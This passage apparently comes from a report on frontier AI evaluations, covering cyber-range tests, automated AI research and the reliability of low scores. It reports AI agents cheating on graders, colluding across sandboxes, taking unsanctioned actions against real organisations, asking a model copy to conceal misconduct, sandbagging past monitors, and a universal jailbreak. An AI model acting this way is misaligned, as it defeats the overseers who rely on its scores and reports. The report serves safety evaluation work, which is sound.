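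Zero Energy also had automatic protection software but no security team, and Help Net Security reports that one of the main Windows protections was switched off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

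### OpenAI's Critical level

High scores on puzzles or known flaws don't show that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical cyber level. Tests on previously unknown flaws help show whether it can exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems, and tests on simulated networks with no planted attack route help show whether it can carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on internal tests and expert judgement. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had met the threshold. Irregular's results would not have been enough for that decision, because Astra failed against fully hardened targets. The attack on the operating system is stronger evidence, but it involved only one hardened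 system and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI still had to judge how far a few successes would carry over to other systems.

The Zero Energy results came three months later, so they provide a partial check on OpenAI's decision. They support it because the models devised an attack from a single goal, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* also reports. They are not conclusive, since nobody was defending the network.

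### Scores with and without safeguards

The institute switched off Astra's cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Testing without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do if they failed or someone stole the model's weights. A developer needs this estimate to decide how strong its safeguards and security must be. To decide whether the existing safeguards are good enough, it also needs a test with them on, which estimates what a user could get from the public version.

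In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each try were independent, eight would give about an even chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Real tries aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk, so the refusal rate alone doesn't measure the protection.

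An expert may also find a universal jailbreak. The Decoder reports that AISI developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. GPT-5.5's high score on The Last Ones therefore remained relevant to the public version, even though the model would have refused such requests from ordinary users.

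### Containment as part of the test

Automatic scoring that checks only the final answer doesn't show how the model got it. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did before trusting a high score. A model that looks for a shortcut outside the test may also harm real people.

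The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began this way. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation*, published in August 2026, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agents also reached four other public services during the same test.

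Anthropic disclosed similar failures at the end of July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic then halted its external cyber evaluations, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

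In AISI's own incident, the institute had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

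Nine of the ten runs came from the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other came from the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Several parts of the set-up contributed to the agents' behaviour. Nobody had told them what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within its limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside those limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, but the test had no monitor of its own. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour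 began.

AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in these tests, and staff must justify it each time. The institute also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route and designs tests assuming that a model may try to go beyond its instructions. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sealed test environment. The following month it found that an agent in such an environment could identify the institute by name and work out who was operating it.

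Researchers can also study this behaviour without involving real people by simulating the outside world. In September the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in such a simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. But OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves better in ordinary work but goes further when it has a difficult attack to complete, which is the situation cyber testers need to plan for.

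Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. A model without internet access can't look up a flaw or download a tool, so it may fail where a real attacker would succeed. The institute ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately. Both versions of Astra solved it despite the restriction, which is convincing evidence of their capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it might have succeeded with internet access.

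## Testing whether a model can do AI research on its own

A cyber test can end with a password that a program checks, but AI research rarely produces a result that is so easy to check. Researchers choose a question, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. It may take months to find out whether an idea was any good.

Developers test whether models can do AI research because that research could begin to speed itself up. Suppose a model doubles the pace, so that a year's progress takes six months. If each resulting model doubles the pace again, the next year's worth takes three months, and the one after that six weeks. This could lead to what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The process could also stall. If every new model needs a two-month training run that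 nobody can shorten, the six-week step is impossible.

Humans may also check less of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automatic monitor examines each action before it takes effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of them reach a person. If the automatic checks miss the same flaws as the agents, a flaw could pass into the next model unnoticed.

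No single task covers all of AI research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divided the work into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one. A model may be excellent at writing code and poor at choosing experiments, so a high score on one task is weak evidence of how well it does AI research overall.

### Fixed engineering tasks

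The early public tests gave models scored machine-learning tasks. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. This let testers compare models with the human entrants. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) was harder. It required models to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21%.

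In METR's RE-Bench (2024), AI agents and more than 60 human experts attempted the same seven research-engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. A two-hour test alone would therefore have been misleading about longer projects.

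Models have since improved quickly at this kind of work. On CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the analysis and get the same results. Anthropic says scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. PaperBench is a harder test of reproduction because the model has to write the code itself.

Anthropic also runs its own task on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

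Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already optimised the code behind a commercial model, so a 52-fold speedup on this task doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The comparison between Claude models is more useful, because they all start from the same code. The comparison with people may overstate the model's ability, since RE-Bench's experts gained a lot from extra time. The task also has a fixed goal, so it can't show whether Claude would have chosen a goal worth pursuing.

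### How METR calculates a time horizon

RE-Bench compared models and people over a few time limits. A time horizon, like those for cyber tasks, puts tasks of many lengths on one scale. To calculate it for software tasks, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a skilled person would need. If *t* is the human time, *p* the chance of success and *h* the 50% time horizon, the curve is:

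ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β sets how steeply those odds fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A curve through these two points has a β of 1, so every doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success:

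| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of only 15 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads both figures off the same curve. The 80% figure is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

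eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon isn't how long a model can keep running. The model in the example might finish a one-hour task in three minutes, but it would still fail half of such tasks. METR uses software tasks because they have clear criteria for success, so the horizon may not carry over to research where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

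Time horizons have grown so fast that METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure them. Anthropic puts the horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR increased the number of its tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

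### When the model cheats

Because there are few long tasks, each result on them matters more, and in June 2026 cheating left METR unable to interpret many of those results. METR (2026) was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR planned to use for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

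| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

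The invented model from the table above shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. It succeeded on 20% of four-hour tasks. Reclassifying some failures as successes doesn't change the model's behaviour, but if it raises that rate to 50%, the horizon grows from one hour to four. If it raises the rate to 70%, the curve becomes so flat that it doesn't fall to 50% until about 310 hours, far beyond any task in the test.

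Each way of counting a cheating attempt has a flaw. Counting it as a failure can underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR believes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks affect how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give a more reliable answer than choosing among the three scores.

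METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but a tester who relies on the trend may miss a sudden jump in capabilities, which this kind of test should catch.

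The cheating is itself evidence of how reliable the model would be as a researcher, because a researcher who games the measure of success produces false findings. An AI system that did so while training its successor could leave the company with a worse model than its scores suggested. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that the company had caught such overt behaviour, but would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

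### Use inside laboratories

Companies can also look at how much of their research AI does in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

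IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. The company sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation.

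By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The ratings are the weakest part of the method. A model may overrate work that resembles its own, and a separate copy of the same model would probably share this bias. Staff may also write less about the parts of a task that they do in their heads, which could make Claude's share look larger in the records. If Anthropic used the same rater throughout, bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, because a constant bias would affect both figures. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index, and they could check it by rating a random sample of tasks themselves.

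Even a perfect index wouldn't measure how much faster the company works. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before. The company would finish in 74% of the time, which is only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026, announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, so these successes are not evidence that the system can work unsupervised.

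Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

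Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies for research, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his reasoning. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each result needs a fixed amount of both, then even instant coding can only double the number of results. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that staff now write more code for each result, or that AI has sped up their other work as well. Anthropic says staff now build exploratory tools and clear up old problems they would once have left alone, which gives some support to the first explanation. It also says people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

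Staff estimates are weaker evidence still. METR (2026) criticised a different survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. By October, some employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

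### Open-ended research

A fully automated researcher would also have to decide what to investigate and recognise when a result is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

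Two projects are too few to show reliably how often agents fail. Even if experts would accept half of all such results, there would be a one-in-four chance of them rejecting both. The study is stronger evidence that good engineering doesn't guarantee good research.

Anthropic obtained a much better result in April 2026 on a problem with a clear score. Its agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and ran every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

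The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's agents could try an idea, see whether their score went up and try another. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such score, because the final test was whether experts found the work convincing. Agents with a numerical target can also try many bad ideas, since a program will discard them. Without such a target, a researcher has to tell the good ideas from the bad.

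Anthropic has tested that kind of judgement separately. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

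Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. In 127 other cases where the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might help a researcher who is about to take a poor next step, but the test doesn't show that its judgement is better overall. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen.

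Outsiders often can't check claims about research agents. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. The share with any reported check that their findings were new was also 38%, though this figure is less certain because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty than about released files. None of the systems built on language models could run a whole research cycle while testing its conclusions against an outside source of truth.

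AI systems have done better in fields where results can be checked automatically. Ding and colleagues point to mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a formal proof, and to FunSearch, a system that kept only programs whose results passed a test. Much of AI engineering resembles these cases because a program can measure speed or accuracy, though choosing a research direction does not.

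### Has progress sped up?

If AI can do some useful research but not all of it, progress should speed up before research is fully automated. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for neglecting this possibility. METR staff then examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

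The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The choice of data affects the estimate considerably. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic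 had not released.

Outsiders who see only public models may therefore miss an acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat. Both he and METR can be right, because they looked at different companies and METR could see unreleased models. But METR's index relies on tasks that are easy to verify, so it could rise quickly while models made little progress on the harder parts of research. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

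The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's understanding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

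Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns a doubling of progress caused by AI, so it matters how much of any speed-up is due to AI. In September 2026 the company had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

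METR's central estimate doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's finding. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. With the same 80% share, AI has raised the pace to only 1.24 times the old rate if the true pace is 1.3 times, but to 2.6 times, well past a doubling, if the true pace is 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, but the public evidence isn't precise enough to tell whether it has.

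In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated how fast progress was accelerating.

Nobody outside the two organisations can fully check these conclusions. Anthropic was allowed to redact any private information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, said many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised a separate report from Anthropic. METR took no payment for the assessment,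 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

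## When a low score can be trusted

One genuine break-in to a test network shows that a model has the ability to do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. Yet developers rely on failures whenever they conclude that a model falls below a capability threshold.

A score that is too high may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, while one that is too low may lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum therefore accepts that developers may send more models for further testing than necessary.

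### What repeated failure rules out

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each run, independently of the others. The chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence, which is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 30 failures, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. Testers would need about 300 failures to lower that limit to 1%. For its *Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute usually ran each task ten times per model. If all ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (the shortcut gives a slightly higher figure for so few runs).

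A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a tester who runs it 30 times has a 55% chance of seeing no successes. Ruling out a 2% success rate at 95% confidence would take about 150 runs, all of them failures.

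Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. If every run fails because the same tool is missing, 300 failures are no more informative than one. A 2% average over 100 tasks may also mean that the model always solves two of them and never solves the other 98, so retrying those 98 would not help. Testers can show whether this is the case by publishing results for each task. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easier for someone breaking into a computer than for someone following laboratory instructions.

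### Weak elicitation and small budgets

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a score reported without a description of the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration rather than about the model. It cites Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which observed that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with a better set-up.

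The AI Security Institute measured this effect on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. It compared models in a basic set-up with models using the best scaffolds built by outsiders. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools or divide a task into steps. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy.

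The amount of compute a model is given can matter just as much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models far more tokens than testers normally allow. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space and submit up to 999 answers per run. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit alone.

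| Test | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench, work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
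| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on the test's own scale |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 problems, and solving one more would add over eight percentage points. The small gains on software don't show that budgets are unimportant there, since testers already use large ones. On cyber puzzles, all ten models the institute had tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are minimum estimates of what they can do.

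Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets and solved harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget could therefore miss more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is.

Feedback also affected the results. In half the runs on the five tests in the table, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, because an attacker usually learns at once whether an attempt worked. The lower figure is a better guide to laboratory work, where a novice following a model's advice may wait days to find out.

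Testers can't try every possible prompt and tool, so they need a rule for when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the attackers in the threat model could realistically achieve. One developer makes a similar commitment in its framework, which Stelling and colleagues scored at 75% on this criterion. They wanted more detail, such as how much computing power the developer assumed attackers would have for fine-tuning. An attacker might also combine two models, one good at ideas and another good at carrying them out, and testing either model alone would not show what the two can do together.

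### Refusals and sandbagging

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a poor answer, can be harder to detect than an open refusal. A tester who sees a refusal at least knows that something is wrong with the score, but a sandbagging model may appear not to know the answer.

The AI Security Institute has confirmed that models can sandbag when instructed to, doing worse on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. Even models with public weights, several generations behind the leaders, can do this subtly. The institute has tested two ways to detect sandbagging. A monitor reads the model's answers and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging.

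On small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, but the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate when the institute tested a larger model on a complex task with tools. Models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can confuse these with deliberate ones. Detection is therefore weakest on the difficult tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

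By late 2025 the institute had also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that sandbagged without being told to. It found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. If the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were independent, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would put the true rate of such reasoning below about 0.11%. If it caught only one case in ten, the limit would rise to 1.1%. The search sets no limit on how often models sandbag without writing about it.

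thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic made a similar check for that model. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from two partly trained versions of the model, and had a model look for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would sandbag in these tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi objects that this could stop being true just when sandbagging becomes a serious danger.

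Results from GPT-6 Astra lend that objection some support. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than older models can. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about the reasoning's form or content 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. These experiments don't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to, but they do make a clean report from a monitor less reassuring for Astra than for the older models.

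### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It doesn't necessarily lower a capability score, because the model may still do its best, but the model could also underperform in the test and perform normally afterwards. Awareness is a more direct problem for tests of propensity (how a model tends to behave), because good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

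In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A test that worked on an early version of a model could therefore be less reliable by the end of training.

The rates in the system card for Astra are higher still. Apollo tested a nearly finished version for deception and sabotage, and in 41.1% of samples Astra's reasoning included a mention of being in a test. The rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort and 50.6% for Astra at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short time for testing.

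OpenAI found lower rates in simulated ordinary coding work, 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the real work it based the simulation on, though that work came from several different models. Even a simulation built from real tasks may therefore contain clues that a model can notice.

All these figures come from alignment tests, so they don't measure how often Astra recognised a test of biological or cyber capability. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 likewise puts evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment, separate from the dangerous-capability evaluations. The recognition rate in capability tests could well be higher, because a multiple-choice question about virology looks much more like an exam than a request to repair code does. Developers could settle this by publishing the recognition rate for each dangerous-capability test alongside the score.

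Such a rate would still count only awareness that a model puts into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness inside six models with public weights. They recorded the models' internal activity on prompts that described the user as either a real person or an evaluator, and built a probe from the difference. Given one real conversation and one test question, the probe correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time at the best layer of each model. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers expressed no awareness of being tested. The probe's reading of a prompt also barely predicted whether the model's answer would mention a test.

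*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring whether a model is aware of being tested and found that they barely correlated. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that model voiced more awareness than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, but another measure indicated less, and Anthropic decided that the other measure was wrong. A single rate can therefore mislead, and a low one doesn't establish that a model failed to notice the test.

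Researchers also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that these edits changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with public weights.

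The effect of test awareness may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes the belief that a test measures ability from the belief that it measures refusal, and links the first to compliance. If that holds for dangerous-capability tests, a model that thinks its ability is being tested could score higher because it is less likely to refuse.

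### When a score is too high

A model may score too high because it saw the answers in training. Suppose it saw 20% of a test's questions and gets those right, and it can answer half of the others. It would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, although its real ability is 50%. Testers can search the training data for the questions, reword them, or write new ones and keep them private. Private questions are safer, but outsiders can't check their quality. The test itself can also reveal an answer, as the label in OpenAI's protein test did.

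Grading errors are especially harmful when success is rare. If a model really succeeds on 2% of runs and the grader wrongly passes 3% of the failures, the reported success rate will be 4.9%, and about 60% of the apparent successes will be false. People should therefore check each rare success before treating it as proof of an ability.

Asking a model to grade itself is even riskier. Ding and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when grading its own work. A program that checks answers is more consistent, but a model can exploit the program's flaws, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's time-horizon tests.

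Scoring can also give a model credit for answers a user would not pick out. McFadyen and colleagues normally counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench in particular, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Many test tasks are also easier than their real-world equivalents. The AI Security Institute tests whether models could copy themselves to new machines by giving them simplified versions of the necessary steps. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to keep access to the new machines. A model that passes the simplified tasks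 may still be unable to carry out the whole sequence undetected in the real world.

A developer that wants to rule out a capability can learn more from a model's failure on an easy version of a task than from its failure on a very hard one. If a model with good tools, a large budget and no refusals can't break into an undefended network, it probably can't break into a similar network that is defended.

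### Remedies and their limits

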